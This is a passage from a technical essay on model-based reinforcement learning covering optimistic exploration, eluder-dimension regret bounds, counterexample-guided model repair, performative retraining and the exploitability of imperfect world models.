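Greedy retraining is the ordinary correction loop, without a margin or a random draw. Suppose the second lever now pays 1 with a probability of 0.9. A greedy learner that tries it once has a 10% chance of getting nothing, in which case it estimates the lever's value as zero and goes back to the first lever for good. Over 10,000 rounds, it earns about 4,000 units less than it would have from the second lever. The correction loop doesn't detect the mistake, because the model predicts 0.5 per round and the learner gets 0.5. An optimistic learner with a 95% margin would try the second lever at least eight times. It would give up after the eighth try only if all eight had failed, which has a probability of one in 100 million.

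Occasional random actions would eventually correct the greedy learner's mistake here, but this can be extremely slow when reaching the reward takes many correct actions. Belomestny and colleagues describe a version of RiverSwim in which the only reward is at the upstream end of a chain and an episode lasts just long enough to swim there. A learner that hasn't found the reward has no reason to prefer either direction, so it moves at random. With 20 states, it has to choose upstream 19 times in a row, a chance of one in 524,288 per episode, and the current may still carry it back. The example uses Q-learning, which has no world model, but a planner would have just as little guidance from a retrained model that predicts no reward anywhere. An optimistic planner assumes there is a reward in the states it hasn't reached, so it swims towards them instead of moving at random.

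Optimism matters more here than thorough planning. *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (2019) shows that a learner that plans only one step ahead (the "greedy" in the title) can still achieve the best possible order of regret, as long as it starts with optimistic estimates of the states' values.

### What the argument assumes

R-max and UCRL2 only work when there are few enough states for the learner to try each state-action pair many times. They learn about each pair separately, so data about one pair don't improve predictions about another. A robot's camera practically never records exactly the same image twice, so if each image were a state, every pair would remain unknown and R-max would explore forever. A learner that generalizes between states can avoid this. Osband and Van Roy bound its regret in terms of the eluder dimension, which measures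 how often a learner using a given model class can fit all past data and still predict the next outcome wrongly.

The true model must also be in the confidence set. If the optimistic app had allowed for errors of only 3 points, it would have predicted 29 for the ring road, and the driver would have stayed on the main road, which had 30. Neural networks can easily produce error margins that are too narrow, as the smaller model in the humanoid experiment did.

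A misspecified model class causes the same problem even with wide margins. For example, in changeable weather the farm track returns 36 on dry days and 25 on wet ones, but the app cannot tell dry days from wet ones. The optimistic app tries every road and settles on the ring road, which returns 31. The best policy takes the farm track on dry days and the ring road on wet days, and averages 33.5. The driver therefore loses 2.5 points a day, and no gap between prediction and reality reveals the loss. Reality must also stay the same or change rarely. Jaksch and colleagues show that restarting UCRL2 on a schedule can handle a limited number of changes, but the regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$.

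Finally, mistakes must be recoverable. Kearns and Singh observe that when rewards are averaged, a learner can make up for its "youthful mistakes", because a bad start counts for less and less. This fails if a mistake leads to a state with no way out. The diameter is then infinite, so UCRL2's bound allows any loss. R-max's guarantee still holds formally, but it measures a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state gives no reward and has no exit, that average is zero for every policy, so a learner trapped there satisfies the guarantee. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore consider their results interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other. When R-max plans, it gives an untried action that would destroy the robot the same maximum value as any other untried action.

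## How many rounds are needed when the model must generalize?

The number of tests that R-max and UCRL2 need grows with the number of state-action pairs. Suppose a machine has 20 on/off switches, and each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings produces a certain output. If the model is a lookup table with one entry per setting, filling it takes about two years at one test a minute. A linear model predicts the output as a base amount plus a fixed effect for each switch that is on, so it has only 21 parameters. An engineer can find them in 21 minutes by testing the machine with all switches off and then with each switch on by itself. The model then correctly predicts the other 1,048,555 outputs without more tests, provided the effects of the machine's switches are additive.

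In a correction loop, the optimizer chooses the tests, and it picks settings with a high predicted output, whether or not they help to find the parameters. With a linear model, this does little harm. Each setting can be written as a list of 21 numbers, with a 1 for the base amount followed by a 1 or 0 for each switch. If a new setting's list is a weighted sum of lists already tested, its output is the same weighted sum of the known outputs, and every linear model that fits the old data predicts it correctly. Without noise, the fitted model can therefore be wrong only when the new list is not such a sum. This happens at most 21 times, whatever the order of the tests, because no more than 21 such lists can be linearly independent.

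### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension extends this count to nonlinear models and to predictions that are only approximately right. Osband and Van Roy adapted it to reinforcement learning from Russo and Van Roy's work on problems without states.

Let $F$ be the model class. Each model $f$ in it predicts an average outcome $f(x)$ for every possible test $x$. In a world model, $x$ is a state and an action, and $f(x)$ is the average next state. A test $x$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on the earlier tests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if, for any two models $f$ and $f'$ in $F$,

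$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\|^2\le\epsilon^2 \quad\text{implies}\quad \|f(x)-f'(x)\|\le\epsilon.$$

A new test $x$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on the earlier tests if any two models that nearly agree on those tests also nearly agree on $x$. Otherwise, $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of them, and a learner that has fitted them all can still mispredict its outcome. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(F,\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every test is independent of those before it, at some fixed tolerance of $\epsilon$ or more.

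For a lookup table, the eluder dimension is at most the number of entries. For a linear model with $p$ features and $n$ outputs, it is at most $np$ times a constant and a logarithmic factor. These factors can make the bound much larger. For the 20 switches, if the squares of the 21 parameters sum to at most 1, Osband and Van Roy's formula gives about 1,011 at a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 21 for exact predictions. If the linear model's output passes through a curve whose steepest slope is $r$ times its gentlest, the bound grows by a factor of roughly $r^2$.

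*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class can have a small eluder dimension without being close to linear. Suppose there are 20 switches, and a lamp lights up when an odd number of the switches in some unknown group are on. There are over a million possible groups, but the eluder dimension is at most 20, because the rule is linear in arithmetic that only distinguishes odd from even. Expressing all these rules as a linear model followed by an increasing curve would require at least 1,023 features.

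The eluder dimension is based on the worst order of tests. Suppose a valve opens once the pressure reaches one of 1,000 settings, or never opens. Repeatedly halving the range finds the answer in 10 tests. But the eluder dimension is 1,000, because an optimizer might raise the pressure one setting at a time, and the valve could open at any of them. So a large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. Li and colleagues note that guarantees based on it can be too loose.

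### How often can a fitted model still be wrong?

When outcomes are noisy, one small discrepancy isn't enough to rule out a model. The learner instead keeps a confidence set of models whose predictions for the past tests are close to those of the best-fitting model, meaning that the squared differences add up to at most $\beta$, a margin that depends on the noise and on the size of the model class. A new test is a surprise if the predictions of two models in the set differ by more than $\epsilon$. As long as the set contains the true model, the best-fitting model can be wrong by more than $\epsilon$ only on surprises.

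The proof that surprises must run out has two steps. Any two models in the set are both close to the best-fitting one, so their squared differences on past tests add up to at most $4\beta$. Suppose a surprise is $\epsilon$-dependent on each of $K$ separate groups of past tests. The two models that disagree about it must have squared differences that add up to more than $\epsilon^2$ on each group, and so to more than $K\epsilon^2$ in total. Since the total is at most $4\beta$, $K$ must be less than $4\beta/\epsilon^2$.

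For the second step, choose $K$ just large enough to make this impossible, and sort the surprises into $K$ groups as they occur. Each one goes into a group on which it does not depend, and by the first step there always is such a group. Within a group, every test is independent of its predecessors, so no group can hold more than $d = \dim_E(F,\epsilon)$ tests. The total is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2}+1\right)d.$$

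The learner updates its model only at the end of each episode of $\tau$ steps, so it may meet the same surprise several times before updating. Osband and Van Roy's version therefore has $\tau$ in place of the 1.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the upper limit is $401d$. That is about 405,000 surprises for the linear model of the 20 switches and 420 million for the lookup table, which would also need a larger $\beta$. A real learner would probably meet far fewer surprises, but the limits show how much the choice of model class matters.

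### From surprises to regret

If at most about $4\beta d/\epsilon^2$ disagreements exceed $\epsilon$, the $t$-th largest disagreement is at most about $2\sqrt{\beta d/t}$. Added up over $T$ steps, the disagreements come to at most about $4\sqrt{\beta dT}$. By the optimism argument, or its averaged version for posterior sampling, regret cannot exceed these disagreements multiplied by the value at stake. Osband and Van Roy obtain, for posterior sampling,

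$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = \tilde O\Big(\sigma_R\sqrt{d_K(R)\,d_E(R)\,T}+\mathbb{E}[L]\,\sigma_P\sqrt{d_K(P)\,d_E(P)\,T}\Big).$$

The first term is the loss from learning the rewards, and the second is the loss from learning the transitions. $R$ and $P$ are the classes of reward and transition functions, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ are the corresponding noise levels. $d_E$ is the eluder dimension at tolerance $1/T$, and $d_K$ is the Kolmogorov dimension, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable functions grows with precision and is roughly the number of parameters. $d_K$ enters through $\beta$, because a learner needs more data to tell more functions apart. $L$ bounds how much future value can change when the average next state shifts by one unit. $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

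The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it can be useful even when there are infinitely many. For a linear system with quadratic costs and $n$ state variables, the regret bound grows like $n^2\sqrt T$, so doubling the number of variables multiplies it by four if the other quantities stay the same.

$d_K$ reflects how much data the learner needs to fit a model, while $d_E$ reflects how often the policies it chooses can lead it to situations whose outcomes those data don't determine. A class of models can therefore be quick to learn from randomly drawn examples but take arbitrarily long to learn to control. The theorem also assumes that the learner can sample exactly from its distribution over models and plan well in the sampled model, which may require a lot of computation.

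### Three optimistic algorithms

Later algorithms apply optimism to large model classes directly. UCRL-VTR, by Ayoub and colleagues, measures the eluder dimension of the model's value predictions instead of its state predictions. When the system behaves like a weighted sum of $d$ known models with unknown weights, the algorithm's regret does not depend on the number of states or actions. Every algorithm has regret of at least order $\tau\sqrt{dN}$ over $N$ episodes of $\tau$ steps on some problem of this kind, so the upper bound for UCRL-VTR is too high by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{d\tau}$.

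*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced LC3 (Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control), which assumes that the next state is a linear function of known features, plus random noise. The features can be nonlinear functions of the state and action, so the system need not be linear. There can be infinitely many features, in which case the regret bound depends on how much information the data can provide about the unknown weights.

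*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) introduces H-UCRL, which works with any model that supplies error margins for its predictions. The table compares the three algorithms with posterior sampling.

| Method | Assumption about reality | Growth of regret | Planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | The true model comes from the learner's prior | $\sqrt{d_K d_E T}$ | Ordinary planning, if the learner can sample a model |
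| UCRL-VTR | A weighted sum of $d$ known models | $d\sqrt{\tau^3N}$ | Intractable in general, efficient for some classes |
| LC3 | Linear in $d_\phi$ known features, with Gaussian noise | $\sqrt{d_\phi(d_\phi+d_x)\,\tau^3N}$ | NP-hard |
| H-UCRL | Within the model's error margins, which vary smoothly | $C^\tau\sqrt{\tau^3N\,I_N}$ | Ordinary planning with extra inputs |

Here $T = N\tau$ is the total number of steps, and $d_x$ is the number of state variables. $I_N$ measures how much uncertainty the model could still encounter in $N$ episodes of data, and $C$ depends on the size of the error margins and how fast they vary. The rates for UCRL-VTR and LC3 assume rewards or costs between 0 and 1 per step.

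LC3's planning step is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it in every case. Kakade and colleagues assume that an oracle solves the problem, but in their experiments they use a form of posterior sampling instead. The experiments therefore don't test the algorithm that the theorem covers.

An experiment by Kakade and colleagues shows how much the features matter. A simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball whose physical properties were unknown. The features were the predictions of six physics simulators, each assuming different properties for the ball, so the learner only had to work out how to combine them. It succeeded within 10 attempts. With general-purpose random features it made no progress, and with features from a neural network trained on 30 good runs it made little. A planner that used just one of the six simulators moved the hand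 to the ball but couldn't grasp and lift it. The learner needed few rounds because the engineers already knew almost everything about the robot.

Random features were good enough for simpler tasks. The method ranked first or second among 11 on five standard control problems, but seventh on Hopper, where contact with the ground makes the motion more complex. With its best setting, it reached the goal of a maze within 50 episodes in every run, and in 25 on average. Random movement and PETS-CEM, a planner that models uncertainty but doesn't seek it out, never reached the goal. But the maze features amounted to a lookup table, so this experiment tests exploration and not generalization.

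### Choosing the error as an extra control

H-UCRL makes the joint choice of policy and model manageable by treating the model's error as something the planner can control. For each state variable, the planner works with the prediction

$$\tilde s' = \mu(s,a) + m(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1\le\eta\le1,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the model's prediction, $m(s,a)$ its error margin and $\eta$ an imaginary control. Suppose that the model predicts a push will move a block 10 cm, give or take 3 cm. The planner may assume any distance from 7 to 13 cm, and it picks whichever helps most. The robot then carries out only the push. If the block moves 8 cm, the new data correct the prediction and narrow the margin. Where data are plentiful, the margin is already small and $\eta$ makes little difference.

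Any planner that can handle the ordinary controls can also handle the imaginary ones, but it has more numbers to choose. The helicopter in Ross and Bagnell's experiments has 21 state variables and four controls, so the planner would choose 25 numbers per step.

But the guarantee is weaker. The imagined run soon reaches different states from the real run, where the error margins may also differ, and this discrepancy can grow with every step. The bound therefore contains the factor $C^\tau$, which is 1,048,576 if $C$ is 2 and an episode has 20 steps, the same as the number of settings of the 20 switches. Curi and colleagues still prove that the average regret per episode tends to zero for Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model whose error margins shrink near recorded data, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

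In most of the experiments, an ensemble of five neural networks supplied the predictions and margins. Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with posterior sampling and with a greedy planner that maximizes the average predicted return. They varied a penalty for using the motors, because a high penalty makes a learner less likely to try movements that have not yet led to reward.

The first task was to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top. Without a penalty for movement, all the methods solved it. With a penalty of 0.1, the greedy planner succeeded only sometimes, and with 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The others left the pendulum hanging, since small movements incur the penalty and bring no reward.

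H-UCRL's advantage depended on the task. When a simulated robot arm had to reach for a target or push an object, all three methods did equally well after 50 episodes. These tasks reward partial progress, so a greedy learner always has some guidance. H-UCRL did better than the other two methods when Curi and colleagues rewarded the arm only for getting close to the target. On the half cheetah, it learned faster than the others at every penalty, including zero.

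Posterior sampling also explores, but it did worse. Curi and colleagues suspect that the ensemble is too small a sample of possible models. One network may be optimistic about the first half of a movement and another about the second half, but posterior sampling follows a single network for the whole episode. H-UCRL can choose a different favourable error at each step, so it needs reliable margins only for one-step predictions.

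### A landscape with one narrow bump

Suppose the machine has 20 dials instead of switches, and a setting $x$ is a list of 20 numbers whose squares sum to 1. The reward is

$$r(x) = \max\big(0,\ \langle u,x\rangle-0.9\big),$$

where $u$ is an unknown setting. The product $\langle u,x\rangle$ equals 1 when the two settings are the same and falls as they move apart. The reward is therefore zero everywhere except in a narrow bump around $u$, where it rises to 0.1. A single ReLU, the simplest common building block of neural networks, can represent any such function. It passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. It needs 20 weights and one constant, so it has 21 parameters, as many as the linear model of the switches.

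The bump covers only about one in 72 million of the possible settings. A test that returns zero rules out only the positions where the bump would have covered the tested setting, which are the same fraction of all positions. If every position is equally likely, the learner needs at least about 36 million tests for an even chance of finding the bump, however it chooses them. Climbing towards higher reward doesn't help it find the bump, because the reward is zero everywhere else.

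Li and colleagues use such bumps to prove that the eluder dimension is exponential in the number of dials. They centre the bumps on settings far enough apart that no bump covers the centre of another. A learner who has found zero at every centre but one can still find a bump at the last. At a tolerance of 0.1, with 20 dials and a suitable limit on the parameters, the eluder dimension is at least 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. With 40 dials, it is at least 95 trillion. The bound on generalized linear models does not apply, because a ReLU's smallest slope is zero, which makes the ratio $r$ infinite.

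Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved a similar bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs exponentially many tests to find the best action, so the difficulty isn't just due to how the eluder dimension counts surprises.

Another of their theorems shows that an optimistic learner can need exponentially many tests even when the true reward is linear in the dials. Someone who knew the reward was linear could find it with 20 well-chosen tests. The learner doesn't know this, and uses a class of two-layer networks that can also represent a linear reward with a bump added. After every test, some network in the class fits all the data and has a bump at an untried setting. The learner tries that setting, finds no bump, and moves on to the next predicted bump. Enlarging the model class protects against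 misspecification, but it can also increase the number of exploits that an optimistic loop has to rule out.

Dong and colleagues propose settling for a local maximum. Their algorithm, ViOlin, drops optimism and trains the model to predict the return and its slope and curvature. It then picks the action with the highest predicted return. The number of tests depends on the complexity of the model class and not on the number of dials, at least for deterministic rewards. But a local maximum can be a poor result. In the landscape with one bump, every setting well away from the bump is a local maximum with zero reward.

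### What this means for large networks

The exponential bounds apply to learners that must succeed for every function a network can express, including those with an isolated bump. Many physical tasks are easier because similar actions usually have similar results. For example, a slightly different push usually moves a block a slightly different distance. When this holds, each test also provides information about similar actions. H-UCRL's results with neural networks after 250 episodes on the half cheetah show that learning with such networks doesn't always take an enormous number of rounds.

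H-UCRL, however, took its margins from five trained networks rather than from every network that fits the data. The five presumably agreed about most of the bumps that a more cautious learner would have had to check. This keeps the number of rounds low, but the learner may never look for a real bump if all five networks miss it. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally provide the reliable margins that the guarantee requires. Engineers can recalibrate the margins on recorded data, but this may do little to correct them in regions that nobody has tested.

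Widening the margins brings back the opposite problem. Dong and colleagues say researchers have not found optimism useful with neural-network models, partly because the most favourable network predicts enormous returns that don't occur in practice.

If the model certifies plans, the bump could be a narrow range of settings that causes an accident. With 20 dials and a bump of the same width, a million tests at random settings would have about a 1.4% chance of finding it.

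## Does patching exploits one at a time ever end?

When a team reports that its correction loop has finished, it could mean that the model has no exploits left, that none remain above a chosen size, or only that the latest search found none. The size of an exploit is how far the real return falls short of the predicted return.

Suppose a tank holds 10 litres, but its modelled capacity is 20. A plan earns a point for each litre that stays in the tank and loses a point for each litre spilled. The learner records only whether the tank overflowed, and each refit lowers the modelled capacity to just below the smallest amount that has overflowed. A tester who pours 15 litres, then 12.5, then 11.25, halving the excess each time, can keep finding exploits forever. But the exploits shrink, and after ten rounds no plan can score more than about 0.02 points below the model's prediction.

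An optimizer would take much longer than this tester, because it always pours as much as the model allows. If it can vary the amount in one-millilitre steps, it pours 20 litres, then 19.999, then 19.998, and so on, so correcting the model takes 10,000 rounds.

To know that only small exploits remain, the team needs a search that can't miss a large one. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a counterexample as an input for which a system breaks its specification. Here, the specification could be that no plan falls more than one point short of its prediction. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the model has no exploit larger than one point. A falsifier is usually faster but may miss some counterexamples, so an exploit of any size may remain even when it finds nothing.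 For example, if 1,000 randomly chosen plans include no exploit, then at 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of all plans are exploits, but an optimizer may pick exactly those.

A verifier also needs a description of correct behaviour that it can use in calculations. Each real-world run gives only one result, so testers can do a complete search in the real world only if the list of plans is short or they know how much the results of similar plans can differ. Most proofs that a loop must end therefore come from computer science and control theory, where the system is a program or a known set of equations.

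### Loops that must end

The simplest proof that patching ends assumes that there are finitely many candidate models, that one of them is true, and that outcomes have no noise. Every wrong prediction then rules out at least the model that made it. The valve in the previous section has 1,001 possible models, so the learner can be wrong at most 1,000 times.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis applies this argument to writing programs. A learner proposes a program that handles all the examples so far, and a verifier either accepts it or returns an example that the program gets wrong. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that this loop must end if the class of candidate programs is finite, but may not if it is infinite. They also show that finding an arbitrary program in the class takes at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension,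 which is the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the program. For the valve it is two, the highest pressure at which the valve stays shut and the lowest at which it opens. Barring a lucky guess, the loop needs between 2 and 1,000 counterexamples, depending on which ones the search returns. The proof assumes that the verifier is never wrong, but with noisy real tests, a single misleading result could rule out the correct model.

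Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects a simplified model of a hardware or software design. The model merges many states of the design into one and allows everything that any of them could do. When a search finds a forbidden run in the model, the method checks whether the design itself can produce that run. If so, the design has a fault. Otherwise, the method splits a merged state to remove the false alarm. A design with a million states allows fewer than a million splits, so the loop must end.

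The simplified model in this method allows everything the design can do and more, so checking it can produce a false alarm but never pass a faulty design. Exploits are the opposite kind of error, because a learned world model may leave out something that really happens, and a bad plan can then pass the check.

If the candidates form a continuum, ruling them out one at a time is not enough. Cutting-plane methods instead remove a fixed share of the remaining candidates with each counterexample. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) uses such a method to find a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that a controller can always reduce. Finding one proves the controller can bring the system to rest. Each candidate is a weighted sum of $r$ fixed functions, so the possible weights fill a region of $r$-dimensional space. When the verifier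 finds a state where the candidate fails, a demonstrator supplies a suitable control for that state. The resulting requirement is linear in the weights, so it cuts off part of the region, including the failed candidate.

A candidate near the edge might remove only a sliver. The learner therefore proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which guarantees that each cut removes at least $1/r$ of the volume. If the weights start between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and the loop gives up once the remaining volume is less than that of a cube with sides of $2\delta$, the number of rounds is at most

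$$\frac{r\,\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{-\ln(1-1/r)}.$$

If $\Delta$ is a million times $\delta$, this gives about 1,300 rounds for 10 functions and 5,400 for 20. The minimum volume is needed because the region could otherwise keep shrinking without ever becoming empty. An empty region proves that no candidate in the class is compatible with the demonstrator, but stopping at the minimum volume doesn't. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, first describe a loop that can run forever on a related problem, then use a cutting-plane argument to obtain a version that ends.

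The spacing of the counterexamples can also limit their number. In *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023), each new counterexample lies a known distance outside the region that the earlier ones span. A bounded space can hold only finitely many points that are at least a fixed distance apart, but the maximum grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A line of length 1 can hold 11 points at least 0.1 apart, while a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can hold more than 10²⁰.

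### What is known about neural networks

Boetius and colleagues studied whether repairing a neural network one counterexample at a time eventually ends. In their loop, a search finds a counterexample, and an optimizer adjusts the network to handle all the counterexamples found so far. They proved that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. For ReLU networks, the loop can run forever if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs.

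The loop can also run forever if the search returns arbitrary counterexamples instead of the worst ones, as with the tester who pours 15 litres, then 12.5, then 11.25. The worst counterexample is the overflowing amount that the model accepts by the widest margin. With steps of a millilitre, that is 10.001 litres, and testing it corrects the model in one round. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends for neural networks with a bounded set of inputs, which is the usual case in practice.

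Arbitrary counterexamples caused no trouble in experiments on repairing networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition. Repairs were faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample it found. Searching for the worst one often saved rounds, but each search took longer. These networks are tiny compared with a billion-parameter video model, so the result may not carry over to world models.

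### Two plans that keep failing

The proofs for finite classes are of little use for analysing a loop in which no model matches reality. Suppose plans A and B both have a true reward of 0, and a safe plan has a true reward of 0.3. The class contains only two models. One predicts a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other predicts the reverse. Both are right about the safe plan. In each round, the learner picks the model with the smaller total squared error on all the data so far, and breaks ties by picking the model that favours A.

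| Round | Plan | Predicted return | Real return | Total error of "A pays 1" | Total error of "B pays 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The loop alternates between A and B forever, even though it keeps all the data. Each failure counts against the model that recommended the plan, but by then the other model has failed about as often. Over 250 rounds, the loop scores 75 points less than the safe plan. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, because no model in the class fits the combined data well.

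A learner that rejected any model the data contradicted would reject both models after two rounds, and the team would learn that the class is inadequate. Fitting by least error always selects a model, even when every model in the class fits badly. Adding a model in which both plans yield 0 would end the loop after at most two failures. Giving more weight to the exploit data would not end it, because the failures of A are evidence for the model that recommends B.

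Intermediate predictions don't help either. Suppose the class allows any model in which A yields $p$ and B yields $1-p$. The best fit is near $p = 0.5$, so the model predicts about 0.5 for each plan. This is still more than 0.3, so the optimizer keeps running A and B.

A cruder safeguard does work here. The team can record each plan's average real return and refuse to run any plan that has done worse than the safe one. This stops the loop after two failures, with a total loss of 0.6. But the record treats every plan separately, so a slightly altered version of A would count as new.

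Posterior sampling has the same problem. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify its behaviour for two options and two models that recommend different options and may both be wrong:

- If one model fits better whichever option the learner tries, the learner settles on that model.
- If each model fits better on data from the option it recommends, the learner settles on one of them, partly by chance, and it may be the wrong one.
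- If each model fits worse on data from the option it recommends, the learner moves between them forever.

The loop never settles with plans A and B, and the safe plan makes no difference because it isn't the best plan under either model. Similarly, a firm can keep switching between a high and a low price because the sales at each price contradict the demand model that led the firm to choose it. Dai and colleagues, who credit Nyarko with discovering such cycles in 1991, expect a learner with many models to abandon most of them and settle on one or a few. A loop with a large model class may therefore be more likely to settle, but not necessarily on a good model.

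### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

In the A/B loop, each plan's reward stays fixed, but the model determines which plans the learner gets data about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such feedback, which also covers predictions that change the outcome itself. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

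$L(\theta',\theta)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta'$ on the data that result from using a model with parameters $\theta$. In round $t$ of repeated retraining, the team uses the model $\theta_t$ and collects the resulting data. The next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, is the $\theta'$ that minimizes $L(\theta',\theta_t)$.

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

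Suppose most drivers in a city use the commuter's app. A long predicted time keeps drivers off a road, so the road takes 40 minutes minus half a minute for each minute predicted. If the first prediction is 20 minutes, repeated retraining changes it to 30, 25, 27.5 and then 26.25, approaching 26.7. If drivers react twice as strongly, the road takes 40 minutes minus the full prediction. A first prediction of 15 then changes to 25, and retraining keeps alternating between the two forever.

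Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In this condition, $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, not the discount factor, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. For the road, with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the travel time must change by less than a minute for each minute the prediction changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. By the theorem's formula, 14 rounds are enough to reduce the distance to a thousandth of its initial value if this factor is 0.5, and 70 if it is 0.9.

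If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining. Taking small gradient steps instead of fully refitting the model doesn't remove the problem, according to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020).

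An optimizer produces similar jumps. If two plans have almost the same predicted return, a tiny change in the model can make the optimizer switch plans, and all the new data then come from the other plan. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves convergence for a version in which the environment reacts smoothly to the policy and a penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. But the penalty may have to be very large. With 10 states, a discount of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.001, the bound in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) requires a penalty weight above 3,160. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they would have little influence on a policy trained with that penalty.

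A stable model is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that policies can have a similar problem.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the convergence conditions by using a random mixture of models. The mixture of all the models a no-regret learner produces becomes stable, however the data change in response. In the problem that alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the prediction settle near 1/2, which is also the best prediction. But this kind of stability concerns only prediction error. In the A/B example with intermediate predictions, the mixture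 is stable because no single model in the class would predict the combined data better, but the mixture still runs A or B every time.

### Can a wrong model be free of exploits?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a wrong model almost always has exploits, if an exploit is any pair of policies that the model ranks in the reverse of their true order. The theorem applies to systems with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that include some policy together with all small adjustments of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, any two transition models rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

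The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If there are no reversed pairs, the two returns must rise in the same directions at every policy. The paper shows that the models then rank all policies identically.

Limiting the optimizer to good policies doesn't help. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. In either set, a correction loop therefore can't remove every reversal until its model ranks all the policies correctly.

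Limiting the policies to a finite list helps with reward hacking, where the reward function is wrong instead of the transition model. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for any finite list and any true reward, some other reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from that theorem and shows that transition models have no such guarantee.

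The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so there is no imperfect model that ranks them differently but safely. The guarantee fails here, but nobody could exploit a model in this example either. The paper leaves open which finite lists of policies allow a model that is both imperfect and safe. For a short list, a loop of testing and retraining can also learn the correct ranking, as the optimistic commuter could by trying all three roads.

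### Settling for small exploits

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore defines two models as $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be half the largest L1 error of the transition model, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, is at most

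$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the team tolerates reversals of up to 1 point, an L1 error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of about 15 steps. An L1 error of 0.0001 allows about 142 steps, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 extends the horizon only about tenfold.

The formula is exact for the worst case, but other models can have smaller reversals. The paper gives two exploitable pairs of models with three states and an effective horizon of 10. Their largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

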